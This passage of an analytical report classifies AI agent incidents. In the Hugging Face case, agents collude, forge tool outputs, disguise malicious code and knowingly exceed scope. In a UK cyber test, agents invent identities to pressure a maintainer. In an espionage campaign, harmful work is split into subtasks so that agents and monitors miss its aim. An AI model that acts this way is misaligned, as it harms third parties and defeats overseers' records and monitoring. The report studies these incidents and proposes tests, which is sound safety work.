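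| Deception: high for attempts, low for success | Agents forged tool outputs and gave malicious changes harmless descriptions | The check that they most wanted to fool didn't exist | Fooling the scorer was a means of passing the test |
| Unintended propagation: low | Agents took up goals from messages that had no authority over them | Most already shared the aim and knew that the attack was out of bounds | The agents chose to join, so labels on outside text wouldn't have stopped them |

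There is unusually direct evidence that the agents knew the rule. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say how many of the agents had it. It searched the full set for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some wrote that they saw no way to do so, although they didn't look for one. They could still have stopped, and at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

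An agent that looked for a way to cheat before it found the board committed an opportunistic violation. The violations it committed after agreeing to work with the other agents should be classified as collusion.

### Coordination, imitation and forged records

The agents' similarity is a reason to be careful with the word "collusion". In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that when one instance of a model misbehaves in some situation, other instances are likely to do the same. A thousand copies facing similar impossible tasks might all have attacked Hugging Face without communicating with each other.

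The timing suggests otherwise, because the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Some agents also set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could help only other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take that risk.

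The dependence could also restrain an agent. One agent had found a way to send email from a hijacked machine and asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident and says that these messages made other models deviate from their goal. That sounds like propagation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so a message from another run was outside text with no authority over it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective," before an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the models' training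 to collaborate might explain such behaviour.

But most of these agents already shared the aim. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The board gave most of them a plan and other agents to work with. An agent that mistook another agent's assignment for an order from its operator would be an exception, and its reasoning when it accepted the assignment could show whether it made this mistake. To measure how much the board contributed, OpenAI could run the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment without any shared channel and count how many agents still try to attack outside systems.

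The deception category needs more than one entry. METR found forged tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the forgeries looked like small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. No scorer was reading the transcripts, so the agents were attempting deception but had no one to deceive. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the forged outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, so both accounts can be right only if the graders and monitors rely on a different record or OpenAI didn't observe those cases.

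Other attempts were aimed at people, or at least appeared in text that people would read. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics, but the change never went live. METR found few signs that agents reasoned about evading humans, but it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading. Sol did not clearly identify the disguised change as malicious and deceptive when summarising it. The low count of attempts to deceive people is therefore less reliable than the count of forged outputs, which investigators can check against the commands.

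An operator who classified the incident only as collusion would close the channel. OpenAI had in effect already done this on 6 July, when it replaced the package server after an outage, which erased an earlier message board. Two days later, the agents had built a new one. They still faced the impossible tasks, and the models retained whatever they had learned in training. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure had increased during training runs behind the main model, in some cases because the behaviour had earned a reward.

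Clear limits might help too. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions used in its Codex product. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, but the software also changed, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

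Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, as Fortune (2026) had in July. Anderson also writes that the agents stayed focused on getting the answers to their evaluations, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Anderson's essay came out the same day as METR's report and mentions that outside investigations were still under way, so he wasn't disputing METR's findings.

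METR's explanation fits the agents' situation. They could already generate the flag for any task, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, so stealing an answer would have gained them little. They lacked a way to make the flag look honestly earned, so they wanted to know what the scorer checked.

However, the agents did take material that might contain answers. They downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The download is poor evidence of motive, because a record of someone else's run could contain a working solution and also show how the scorer judged it.

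METR's figures support both explanations. METR used a model to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
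| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two tags, since 97 had one and 89 had the other. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR says the two motives are often ambiguous, and it didn't have time to check the tags in detail. These figures make the scorer the more likely main motive, but a large minority of agents may have wanted answers.

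Investigators could study the question further with the existing transcripts by recording what each agent searched for first once it had access to Hugging Face's files, without looking at the reasons it gave. A search for grading code would suggest that the agent was after the scorer, while a search for a worked attack on its own target would suggest that it was after answers. Investigators could also check what made agents stop. One coordinator aimed to find a link between Hugging Face and the system that resets the target programs, and it seems to have given up when other agents found none.

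Comparing agents that had already seen their flag with agents that hadn't might be more informative. Those that had seen it called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find that moment in the transcript and disqualify them. A genuine solution alone would have been of little use to them. If the agents had mainly wanted solutions, those that hadn't seen their flag should therefore have joined at a higher rate. Equal rates would suggest that agents joined because of the scorer, or simply imitated one another.

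The most direct evidence would come from a rerun in a sealed simulation, with one group of agents given the scorer's full code and another given working solutions. If the first group stopped attacking and the second didn't, the motive was to get the scorer's code. If attacks stopped only when agents had both, they wanted both, just as the coding agent with two reasons to delete a cache intended both results. Agents that kept attacking even then were probably following their peers. Solutions could be supplied only for the solvable tasks.

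The main obstacle is that OpenAI has restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack. METR could not query it, and GPT-5.6 Sol may not behave the same way.

The right fix depends on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If they wanted solutions, OpenAI should keep solutions out of reach. If they wanted to understand the scorer, OpenAI could have told them truthfully that only the flag counted. They would then have had no need to attack Hugging Face, but they could have cheated by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Removing the impossible tasks is a better fix because it removes a reason for both the attack and the cheating.

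### False identities in a British cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), records 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

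Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions, which came from ten runs, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Determining which model was more likely to misbehave would also require the number of attempts by each.

Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that some agents created fake online identities to try to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it.

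| Label and confidence | Evidence for | Evidence against | What the label alone would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: high for the attempt, unresolved for success | Fake identities add pressure only if the maintainer believes in them | The attempt failed, though that doesn't show what the maintainer believed | AISI had set no explicit limits on what the agents did online |
| Collusion: medium | Agents coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created | An agent can use an abandoned account without any shared plan | A lone agent can invent identities too |
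| Opportunistic violation: low | Internet access gave the agents an opening, and AISI calls the actions unsanctioned | The agents may have had no relevant rule in their context | The agents tried to mislead a person, whatever the rules were |

The deception label depends on the purpose of the invented identities. An agent needs an account to propose any change, so a single account under an invented name would be weak evidence of deception. Using invented people to pressure the maintainer is stronger evidence, because the agent is then relying on the maintainer's false belief to get approval. AISI more cautiously described "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

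The evidence for a knowing rule violation is much weaker than in the Hugging Face case. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. An agent might still have inferred that a volunteer's project was off-limits, or it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. AISI's description of the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations" is compatible with that mistake. An agent that made it would still have been trying to deceive whoever approved the code, so the deception label would still apply, but the evidence for a knowing rule violation would be even weaker.

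To test this, AISI could repeat the challenge in a simulated copy of the internet and tell some agents that they may act only on the machines in the challenge. If those agents don't use false identities, the original agents had lacked a clear limit. If they still do, a clearer instruction won't be enough and the test environment has to block such contact. Telling a third group that the maintainer is a real volunteer, without giving them the rule, would show whether the agents had misunderstood the situation.

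Anderson describes both this incident and the Hugging Face intrusion as collusion "in settings meant to be independent", although he considers this one less serious. His strongest evidence is that instances of Mythos 5 used public repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. The shared accounts are weaker evidence, because an agent that finds a login left behind by an earlier run may use it as it would any other tool. To support collusion, the record would have to show that an agent had left the login for others to use, or that agents in different runs had divided up the work of persuading the maintainer.

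### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the third case, people supplied the harmful aim. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, the group's human operators assigned instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to removing data.

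According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the operation independently. The operators had told Claude they were a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests.

They also divided the work into steps, because a single step, such as scanning a network, looks like a normal part of a security test.

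| Label and confidence | Evidence for | Evidence against | What the label alone would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people, outside the four categories: high | Human operators planned the campaign and set the agents' tasks | None of substance, although Claude did most of the work | The division of work hid the purpose from the agents |
| Deception of the agents by the operators: high | The operators posed as a security firm | An agent that saw enough of the work might have doubted the story | Splitting the task could have helped even without a cover story |
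| Unintended propagation: low | Agents passed on and carried out a plan whose aim they need not have shared | The instructions came from users, who normally have the authority to give them | The users themselves were the attackers |
| Collusion between agents: low | The agents' work fitted together into an attack | They coordinated as their users had asked | Each part may have looked legitimate to the agent that did it |

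The agents' share of the work is not evidence of their intent, since an unwitting agent can do 90% of a job. To test whether the agents shared the operators' aim, an investigator could give copies of them the same subtasks and state the true purpose. If the copies refused, that would suggest the original agents had acted on the cover story. If the copies carried on, the original agents may have been willing to do the work without being deceived.

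According to Anderson, the group had Claude itself break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other instances. An investigator should give the instance that did the splitting its own label, because it must have seen more of the plan than the others did. If it believed the cover story, it was dividing up a security test, as any orchestrator would. But if it made the subtasks look harmless so that the other instances wouldn't refuse them, it was deceiving those instances on the operators' behalf. Its instructions and its reasoning at that step could show which happened.

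This case resembles unintended propagation in that the purpose of the work got lost as the work passed from agent to agent. The usual remedy, attaching the stated purpose to every subtask, would have done little good, because each agent would have read that it was helping with a defensive test. The operator has to check whether that claim is true, for example by asking the organisation under test whether it gave permission.

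Anthropic's monitoring also had to catch a pattern that appeared only across several subtasks. Anderson says the monitoring failed when the attackers spread the harmful work across agents, and cites research in which monitors that check one agent's record at a time miss such attacks. Closing the attackers' accounts removes one group with a harmful aim, but the next group can divide its work in the same way unless the provider examines related subtasks together.
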